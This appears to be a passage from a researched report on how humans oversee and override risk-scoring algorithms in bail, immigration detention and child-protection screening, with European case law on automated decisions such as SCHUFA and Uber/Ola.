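It also became harder to establish who was responsible. An officer could say that she had followed the risk assessment, and ICE could say that its officers made the decisions. US law added to the difficulty because courts cannot review ICE's discretionary decision to detain a particular person. The plaintiffs therefore had to prove that thousands of separate decisions amounted to a policy that ICE denied having.

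They persuaded Hellerstein partly because the tool kept rating people low-risk after it stopped recommending their release. Hausman could show that ICE had detained without bond 310 of the 322 people rated low-risk only because ICE's own records contained those ratings.

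## Bail judges who overrule risk scores, and whether they should

In 2011, six years before ICE stopped its detention tool from recommending release, Kentucky's legislature added a recommendation of release to a risk score that bail judges already used. Judges became more lenient, although they still departed from the recommendation in about half of the cases it covered. Economists have since estimated how much the recommendation itself changed judges' decisions. Economists have also tested, in a city elsewhere in the US, whether judges who overrule a score do better than the score alone.

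### Kentucky's score and the 2011 reform

After an arrest, a US judge decides whether the person can wait for trial at home. The judge may release the person without payment or set money bail, a sum the person must post before leaving jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom Kentucky police arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

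A pretrial risk score estimates the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes the version that Kentucky used from March 2011. A court employee answered twelve yes-or-no questions and added up the points, to a maximum of 24. A pending case added 7 points, an earlier misdemeanour conviction added 2, and having no verified local address added 2. A defendant with all three scored 11, which counted as moderate risk (6 to 13). A previous missed court date (2 points) and a felony conviction (1 point) would raise the score to 14, the lowest score that counted as high risk.

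The employee then phoned a judge, who heard about the case and decided within a few minutes, without seeing the defendant. The employee could tell the judge the risk level but did not give the points.

In June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, made release without money bail the recommended outcome for everyone at low or moderate risk. It recommended nothing for people at high risk. Judges now had to consider the risk level, and give a reason if they wanted money bail despite the recommendation. In practice, a couple of words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

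The legislature recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, meaning those with fewer than 14 points. This was a large change, because about 90% of defendants were in that group and judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that to match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for people with fewer than 4 points. The legislature had to choose the cutoff itself, because the score could rank defendants by risk but couldn't determine how much risk to accept.

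### How often judges departed, and how the effect faded

The economist Megan Stevenson published the first study of the reform in 2018. The share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, according to The Intercept (2020), but more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016. Stevenson attributed the decline to judges returning to their earlier habits. Kentucky also replaced the score with a different one in July 2013, so the later figures do not reflect only judges' responses to the original tool.

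Albright's estimates imply that in the first two years, judges released a little under half of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, up from 31% before the law. Even then, they therefore overrode the recommendation in about half of these cases, far more often than one would expect if the law had left them with only nominal control.

Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac also examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia in a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018). They found that the reforms had little or no effect on how many people the two states locked up, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. In Kentucky, waiving money bail does not reduce the number of people in jail if the defendant would have paid anyway.

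Judges' freedom to overrule the scores did not necessarily help defendants. In an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright (2024) reported that judges followed the lenient recommendation unevenly, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same scores. The 2025 version leaves this result out.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

Courts usually adopt risk scores and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell which one changes judges' behaviour. In Kentucky, judges could hear the risk level both before and after the law that introduced recommendations, and the formula stayed the same from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013. Albright reasoned that if a recommendation only conveys information, the law should not have changed judges' behaviour, because it gave them no new information about any defendant.

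She analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions from that period, though her main results table lists 142,466. She left out offences for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because that rule would also have changed the mix of defendants.

Judges treated high-risk defendants, the comparison group, much as before. Relative to that group, release without money bail rose by about 16 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, an increase of roughly 50%.

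This comparison involves people with very different records, so Albright also compared defendants with nearly the same score, 13 or 14 points. After June 2011, only those with 13 points were recommended for release. The table shows how much more often judges gave lenient bail to people just below each of the scale's two cutoffs than to people just above it.

| Line on the scale | What changes at the line | Gap before the law | Gap after the law |
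|---|---|---|---|
| Between 13 and 14 points | Risk level and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Between 5 and 6 points | Risk level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

Even before the law, there was a gap in lenient bail at a risk score of 14, because the label changed there from moderate to high and people just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. The law widened the gap by 6.2 percentage points. Judges gave lenient bail to 16% of people with a score of 14, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40% on that rate.

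Some of that increase might have come from judges who had never asked for the risk level until the law made them consider it. This can be checked by comparing people who scored 5 with people who scored 6, because their risk levels differ but the recommendation is the same. The gap in lenient bail between them before the law was 80% of the gap afterwards, which suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30–40%, for people near the line where the recommendation changes. Her 2024 draft had put the increase at 50%.

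She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk points. A judge hardly needs a score to see that such people are low-risk, but the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The comparison is persuasive, although it includes less than three months of data from before the law. The data end in mid-2013, so they measure how strongly judges responded at first but not how much of that response lasted.

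### Why a recommendation can make a judge more lenient

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a lenient decision that goes wrong less damaging to the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but a needless detention, like a needless loan refusal, is hard to prove. After the law took effect, a judge whose lenient decision went wrong could point out that the legislature had recommended release.

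In Albright's model, a judge compares two expected costs. She sets money bail when

P(misconduct) × (cost of misconduct) > P(detention) × (cost of detention),

where P(misconduct) is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released without money bail, and P(detention) is the chance that he will stay in jail because of the bail. Both costs are the criticism that the judge herself expects.

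Suppose 40% of the people for whom a judge sets money bail can't pay it and are detained. She gives each of these detentions a weight of 1, and misconduct by someone she released without bail a weight of 4. She then sets money bail for anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 10%. If the recommendation halves her blame for misconduct, reducing its weight from 4 to 2, the cut-off rises to 20%, even though she has learned nothing new about the defendants.

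The reasoning behind the override threshold also applies when the recommendation favours a decision the judge would otherwise be afraid to make. In Kentucky, the recommendation gave judges who already wanted to release someone an official reason to do it.

This protection applies whether the recommendation is to release or to detain. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of competitive partisan elections, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so the extra caution seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

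Albright's evidence that the recommendation mattered is stronger than her evidence about why. Court records do not show whether a judge was worried about blame, and there are two possible explanations that don't involve that worry. The law also made judges give a reason for demanding money, which added a little effort, and some judges may have thought they ought to respect what the legislature had asked for. New York judges have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to, which is consistent with Albright's account, though it comes from another state.

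Reducing blame can also go too far. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) use a theoretical model to show that people can become too responsive to a recommendation when it affects what they want as well as what they believe. They suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation, and show that this can improve the final decisions. A court could apply this by recommending an outcome only when the risk score is clear.

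### The case for fewer overrides

Kentucky's experience shows that a recommendation can free a judge to be lenient, but not that she makes good decisions about whom to release. An influential 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm making the bail decisions could cut the number of people in jail by 42% without increasing crime. The study compared judges with an algorithm working alone, so it did not test whether a judge who sees a score and sometimes overrules it might do better than either.

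*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies how bail judges overrule risk scores, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant would miss court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16% of defendants, and releasing everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

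Judges could overrule the tool for any reason. They released 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. They overruled 18% of its recommendations overall.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of her defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. Comparing judges only by how many of the people they release get into trouble would be unfair, because a very strict judge would look good even if she chose badly.

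That requires estimating how people would have behaved if the judge had released them. The researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned people arrested at the same time and place to judges almost at random. Judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released many more than others. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the court released everybody. They repeated this for groups of defendants with risk scores below various cutoffs to estimate the algorithm's results at lower release rates.

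Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, with a 95% margin of error of about 28 percentage points. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The researchers report the same 90% and 10% in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

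These are percentages of judges, not of overrides. A judge can do worse than the algorithm overall and still be right in many of the cases where she overruled it.

Overruling the algorithm may do considerable harm. The 2023 paper estimates that following it at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, counting missed court dates. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people judges released, against an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct if released, so judges would have been jailing safer people than they let go. But the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about two points, and that alone would allow a rate among detained people of anywhere from zero to about 20%.

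The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for people with similar records. The difference seems to have come from how they used information the algorithm did not have. The worse judges were more reluctant to release people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted risk particularly well. Their release rate also fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after a different defendant, out of jail awaiting trial, was arrested for a serious violent crime, while the better judges' rate did not fall. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

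Hoffman, Kahn and Li similarly found in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) that managers who overruled a hiring test more often ended up with worse hires overall. Among the bail judges, however, the override rate did not distinguish good judgement from bad.

Angelova and colleagues also cite two studies of doctors, and their results are more mixed. In one, when doctors departed from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat, they mostly had no measurable justification. In the other, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew when an exception made sense.

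### What the accuracy figures leave out

One objection is that a judge must consider more than the outcome an algorithm predicts. She may know that jail would leave a defendant without a job or his children without a carer, and decide to release him despite a slightly higher risk. If he then missed court, the study would count her decision as a failure.

This objection is weaker in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers checked whether the worse judges were pursuing some other reasonable goal. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of the same risk more equally. A similar test would be much harder to interpret in sentencing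 or child protection, where the law gives officials several aims.

Even in bail cases, the test covers only part of the decision. Comparing a judge with the algorithm at her own release rate shows whether she chose the right people to release, but not whether she released the right number. Kentucky's choice of 14 points over 4 was a decision about how many people to release, and the legislature could not have settled it with better predictions.

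The study also counts defendants as detained if they could not pay their bail, so a judge who set bail at $1,000 expecting the defendant to go home might have overruled the algorithm by accident. The worse judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than the better ones for defendants with similar risk scores, and their results were particularly poor when they did. Some of their errors may therefore have come from not knowing what defendants could afford. Telling judges about defendants' finances might fix those errors without taking away any of the judges' authority.

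A more technical objection is that nobody observed what the detained people would have done if released, and the result depends heavily on how researchers estimate it. If they ignore the rota and assume only that somewhere between none and all of the detained people would have got into trouble, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. The 90% figure depends on extending the trend among the lenient judges to a release rate of 100%.

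The extension is fairly short, because some judges released over 95% of their defendants. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge for each range of scores, and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Missing data is therefore unlikely to explain the finding. However, misconduct also includes new arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on what defendants do.

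These results support limiting some overrides, but penalizing all of them would be a crude way to do it. When the researchers split the judges into two groups by likely performance, the worse group raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the algorithm, and the better group lowered it by 1.5. Both groups overruled the algorithm equally often, so a general penalty would discourage good overrides along with bad ones. A court could not easily restrict only the weaker judges either, because most judges' individual results were too imprecise to rank them reliably. The researchers suggest regularly telling judges what happened to the people they released, which would at least give the judges a chance to learn.

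The average is also weak evidence of whether a judge would catch a rare but serious fault in the tool. Suppose a court banned overrides and this prevented 300 offences a year, or 3,000 over a decade. If a software error once in that decade gave dangerous people low scores and led to 500 extra offences before anyone noticed, the ban would still look worthwhile by the number of offences. It would look much worse if the 500 included several murders that a judge reading the file could have prevented.

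Judges who are poor at ordinary predictions might still notice that a man with three convictions for violence has the lowest possible score, though they might miss it, especially after years under a rule against overruling scores. The bail study cannot show whether they would notice, because it measured how judges performed with a tool that was working as its designers intended. Better evidence comes from places where people were given wrong scores, as some child-protection screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were.

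## Child-protection screeners who caught wrong scores: Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. In August 2016 its staff began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a statistical model that scores the risk to each child in a report. For more than a year, a software fault made some scores wrong. The staff did not know about the fault, but they often made the decision the correct score would have suggested.

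### From the call to the decision

A screener takes the call, perhaps from a teacher or a relative, looks up the family in the county's databases, and then runs the tool. The tool's first version had two models. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. Each model scored every child from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score. If one child scored 1 and 15 and a sibling scored 10 and 3, she saw 15.

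The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. If any child's foster-care score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, but a supervisor can override this default by documenting a reason. In December 2018, the county introduced a second version of the tool, which added a default against investigating the lowest-risk reports (Allegheny County, 2019). State law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the score, so studies of the tool exclude them.

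### How the fault tested the staff

The fault made the tool read some entries in the county's records as zero, so a parent with several earlier reports could look like a parent with none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were usually too low. Screeners could see the correct entries if they opened the databases themselves.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports that staff were free to decide either way and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. If staff had simply followed the displayed scores, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate.

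Staff also overrode "mandatory" labels more often when the labels were wrong. They chose not to investigate 34% of all the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, and 43% of those that should not have had the label.

Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They treated reports with inflated scores much like reports with correct ones, except at the top of the scale. One possible explanation is the override threshold, since a screener who dismisses a report about a child in danger may have to answer for a death, while a needless investigation mostly harms the family. The study did not test this explanation.

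Later decisions suggest that the screeners' suspicions were right. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county later provided services in more than half of the cases where the displayed score was too low and in 15% of the others. The caseworkers who investigate reports do not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

Staff who ignored the tool would also have passed this test, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found that its introduction in August 2016 changed staff decisions. Before then, staff investigated 58% of the reports that would have deserved a mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. Yet they investigated these high-risk reports about as often even when the screen showed a foster-care score more than 12 points too low. Perhaps staff learned from the tool to look for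 the kinds of history it counted, but the data are not enough to confirm that.

A score counts as wrong in this study if it differed from the one the tool would have given with correct data, whether or not it matched the child's actual risk. Some of the recalculated scores may also reflect later information, such as a change in who was identified as the perpetrator, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the false zeros. The study is good evidence that staff can compensate for a broken tool, which the bail study could not test.

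### What discretion did to racial disparities

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They reported that the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates was 9 percentage points under the staff and would have been 20 under the tool alone. The county then sent them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work:

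| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Staff therefore prevented most of the disparity that automation would have added, but the disparity remained close to its level before the tool. Rittenhouse (2026) and two co-authors who had helped build the tool reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that its introduction reduced racial disparities in investigations and in removals of children from their homes. The two findings are compatible, since staff using the tool may have produced smaller disparities than staff or the tool would have alone. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a risk-scoring tool in child protection, also found that access to the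 scores reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

Staff mostly narrowed the gap by discounting history they thought was irrelevant. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, quotes a worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison sentence as having "nothing to do with what's going on today". In another case the tool gave the maximum score of 20, but the screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody. Black families in the county have more contact with public agencies on average, so discounting old records tends to lower their investigation rate. One supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". But five caseworkers said they considered race, because they thought people were quicker to report Black families.

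It is unclear whether staff were more accurate than the tool. In the first analysis, the tool's decisions counted as correct for 51.0% of children and the staff's for 46.5%. With the better data, the tool's were correct for 48.4% and the staff's for 50.4%. Both analyses judged a decision by whether the child later entered foster care or was soon reported again, and an investigation can affect those outcomes. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither the staff nor the tool could be called more accurate. Most of the bail judges, by contrast, did worse than their algorithm.

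### Criticism and the county's replies

Critics argue that the tool penalizes poor families because it relies on records held by public agencies. The county's data include a family's use of public services but not therapy it pays for privately. Six caseworkers and three supervisors told Cheng and colleagues that the tool scored families with more official records too high and those with fewer too low.

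The county responded that, for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families got without them. It also removed benefit records from the second version. The writer Virginia Eubanks and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform worried that such tools might one day make the decision alone, perhaps to save money. County leaders replied that the AFST never makes the decision alone.

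Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page adds that an independent ethical review found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. But according to Cheng and colleagues, an evaluation the county commissioned from a Stanford researcher found that the tool made decisions to investigate more accurate, may have made decisions not to investigate slightly less accurate, and did not reduce the share of reports investigated.

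The tool's treatment of parents with disabilities remains in dispute. *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, a local campaign page, lists Associated Press reports that the tool may flag these parents and that the Justice Department was scrutinising it. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, July 2026), a newsletter article hostile to these tools, reported that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry had been open since 2022 without public findings.

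The county still describes the tool as in use. According to the same newsletter, a 2026 federal programme offers state, territorial and tribal child-welfare agencies up to ten grants, worth $6 million in total, to pilot predictive analytics.

### Pressure to agree

In July 2021 Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors at the county's office. They report in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022) that several felt they should not disagree with the tool "too often". An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory labels. Nobody knew of an official limit, but staff felt that in some months they had crossed an unspoken one. Some admitted agreeing with the tool against their own judgement.

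To override a mandatory label, staff also had to write an explanation, which they found tedious. The county intended this step to make them reflect and to collect feedback on bad scores. But staff said they often got no reply, or one explaining why the score was right, and some gave up. They believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to.

They also felt some pressure in the other direction. Caseworkers complained about investigations that seemed pointless, and a supervisor who had approved one because of the score could not easily explain the decision to a colleague who had never seen the score. In the override formula, those complaints raise F, the penalty for following a wrong recommendation. The interviewees described scrutiny and disapproval, a milder pressure than the threat of dismissal that former naviHealth employees reported. The Allegheny interviews took place several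 years after the decisions that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, so the pressure may have been weaker when staff were correcting the faulty scores.

### What made it possible to override the tool

The best-supported explanation is that staff had information the tool lacked. De-Arteaga and colleagues could only infer this, but Kawakami and colleagues later observed it. One screener described a high score that seemed to be due to the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Others recognised when separated parents were reporting each other during a dispute, with each report raising the score. However, no study has compared these screeners with others who could see only the score, so it is unknown how much of their success depended on the extra information.

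They also had time to use it. A screener spent 25 to 35 minutes on an average call, including the report, far longer than Cigna's doctors spent on a denial. Nobody has tested whether Allegheny's screeners would miss more errors if they had to work faster.

Staff clearly could override the label, since they declined to investigate about a third of the reports labelled mandatory. Cheng and colleagues, who counted children rather than reports and used recalculated scores, put the share at 21%. Neither figure measures how many more overrides there would have been without the written explanation.

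The role of management is the least certain. Supervisors must have tolerated much disagreement, because screeners could not override a mandatory label without them. But the monthly reviews suggest that their superiors' tolerance had limits. No study has compared offices whose managers were more and less accepting of disagreement.

Caseworkers elsewhere also disagree with risk scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of their discussions and found that they ignored middling scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it put too much weight on the past or missed the context, which are much the same reasons Allegheny's staff gave. These reasons could be right in a particular case, but caseworkers can also easily give them for any score they dislike.

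### Screeners who have never worked without the tool

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that the screeners also succeeded because they had learned to read case records before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this by comparing 11 senior screeners with 16 who had joined after the tool was introduced. The newer screeners followed the scores more closely and investigated less often at any given score, but there was no evidence that they were worse at compensating for the fault.

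This is encouraging, though 27 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. The newer screeners also had less than two years in the job during the period when researchers could compare displayed and corrected scores. They worked in a shared room where colleagues discussed difficult cases, so they may have picked up habits that could disappear as the older screeners leave. By 2021, four of the nine screeners interviewed had never done the job without the tool.

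Medicine offers some evidence on whether people lose a skill when AI helps them with it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, which looked at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these before their clinics adopted AI for routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. Because the study was a before-and-after comparison, a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

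A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other patients, and that the effect may wear off. But the margin of error in the Norwegian result includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

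The doctors in both studies could already do the procedure unaided. Even the inexperienced Norwegians had performed at least 100 colonoscopies, so neither study shows what happens to people who learn a job with AI from the start. Spotting a polyp is also very different from judging whether an angry ex-husband is telling the truth. Allegheny could test this more directly by hiding the score on a random sample of reports until screeners had recorded a recommendation, then comparing the newer screeners' decisions with those of colleagues who had worked without the score.

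## A credit score that counted as the decision: SCHUFA and Europe's legal tests

Allegheny's screeners disagreed with their tool often enough to show that they still had some control over the outcome. When employees almost always agree with a score, a court may have to decide whether they made the decision. This matters in Europe, where people have stronger rights against a decision that no human made.

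Those rights come mainly from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The EU's highest court treats Article 22 as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. An organisation may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must have safeguards such as the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the decision. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

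### The gap left by the word "solely"

Article 22 applies if a bank's software refuses a loan by itself. But if an employee has to click "confirm" first, the bank can argue that a person made the decision. The applicant would then lose its protections, even if the employee confirms every refusal without reading it, as in the quasi-automation that Wagner described.

Wilson and colleagues think that the vast majority of AI deployments probably fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, noted that partly automated decisions carry many of the same risks of discrimination. One of his reasons was that employees may follow a computer's advice in order to limit their own responsibility.

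In 2018, Europe's data protection authorities adopted guidance to try to close the gap. Under it, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But the guidance does not bind courts.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is Germany's dominant credit bureau. It holds records on 67.9 million people and sells scores that estimate how likely each of them is to repay a debt. In the SCHUFA judgment, formally *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case of a woman it identified only as OQ.

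In July 2018 OQ applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank, according to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment, but it sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". TeamBank refused the loan.

OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what information it held about her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

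This defence relied on the bank's formal authority. If the court had accepted it, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA could have refused on the ground that it had not made a decision, and TeamBank would generally not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The CJEU rejected the defence in December 2023. Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. The score affected OQ significantly because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases".

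A score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges closed the gap by counting the calculation of the score as the decision. SCHUFA has already done that calculation without human involvement by the time a bank employee reads the file, however carefully the employee reads it.

Credit scores remain legal after the ruling, but a credit bureau whose scores are decisive now needs one of the three exceptions. Germany's existing law on scoring might not provide one, because it regulates how companies use a score and not how a bureau creates it. German legislators drafted a new provision to fill this gap. The technology industry association Bitkom (2026) supported the aim but argued in February 2026 that the draft still did not provide legal certainty.

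### What an applicant has to prove

The CJEU accepted the German court's account of lending practice, but did not find that every bank follows SCHUFA's scores. The outcome therefore rests on a factual finding, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) noted. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring*, pointed out that the judges did not say when a score stops being decisive or how anyone could prove it.

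PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts have since disagreed about this. A regional court in Bayreuth presumed that the score was decisive, partly because companies pay for it, and required SCHUFA to prove otherwise. SCHUFA failed to do so, and the court awarded the applicant €3,000. A court in Leipzig went further and held that an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough.

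Appeal courts in Nuremberg and Munich have required much more from claimants. According to OLG München (2025), the higher regional court in Munich, claimants must show that a decision in their own case rested solely or at least decisively on the score. The courts also reason that lending rules require banks to consider other factors, such as income and assets.

This standard is hard for an applicant to meet, because she usually sees only the refusal while the bank has the records of how it used her score. The presumption in Bayreuth places the burden on a company that is better able to find out how the bank used it. But it could also be unfair to SCHUFA, which does not make the loan and may not know how much weight a particular bank gave the score.

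OQ's case returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in her favour in late 2025. TeamBank had said the score was only one factor among many, including income and existing debts. The court applied Article 22 anyway. TeamBank checked the score for every application and used it at several stages, and SCHUFA had a special version of the score for this type of loan. A lender therefore can't avoid the SCHUFA ruling just by listing other factors.

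OQ won an explanation of her score. Under the judgment, SCHUFA must tell her which data it used and rank them by their influence on the score, but it can keep its formulas secret. IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, reports that the court considered general information insufficient and left the regulator to choose how to make SCHUFA comply. The judgment came more than seven years after TeamBank refused the loan.

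Austrian authorities have applied the same reasoning. In September 2025 the country's data protection authority barred the credit bureau KSV1870 from producing a man's credit score for automated decisions without his consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), treated profiling as itself a decision when it is decisive for a specific further decision.

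Germany's Federal Court of Justice may take a narrower view. At a hearing in June 2026, its judges suggested that calculating a score is not necessarily automated decision-making, according to Ad Hoc News (2026). They scheduled their ruling for 21 October.

### Uber and Ola: what did the reviewers do?

The SCHUFA judgment helps when one company calculates a score and another uses it. When a single company does both, a court may have to examine what the company's reviewers did. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did this in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

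Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It said the software had not made the decisions alone, because employees in a specialist team had reviewed the evidence. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than "a purely symbolic act". For example, Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

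In the case against Ola, the appeal court also treated some of the software's intermediate outputs as automated decisions, including scores for how likely a driver was to be committing fraud. The CJEU adopted similar reasoning eight months later.

The Amsterdam judges expected the company to show that its human review was real, while the Munich judges expect the applicant to show that the score was decisive. If neither side has good evidence, the applicant would tend to win in Amsterdam and lose in Munich.

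### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but Parliament replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

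The Act makes it law that a person who merely clicks a button does not count as human involvement, which the European authorities had said only in guidance. But it also makes human involvement matter less legally, because the UK now generally allows automated decisions, whereas Article 22 bans them with three exceptions. The UK keeps tight restrictions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant automated decisions, a company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention.

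A British lender whose reviewers have no meaningful involvement in decisions can therefore keep using its system if it provides these safeguards. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

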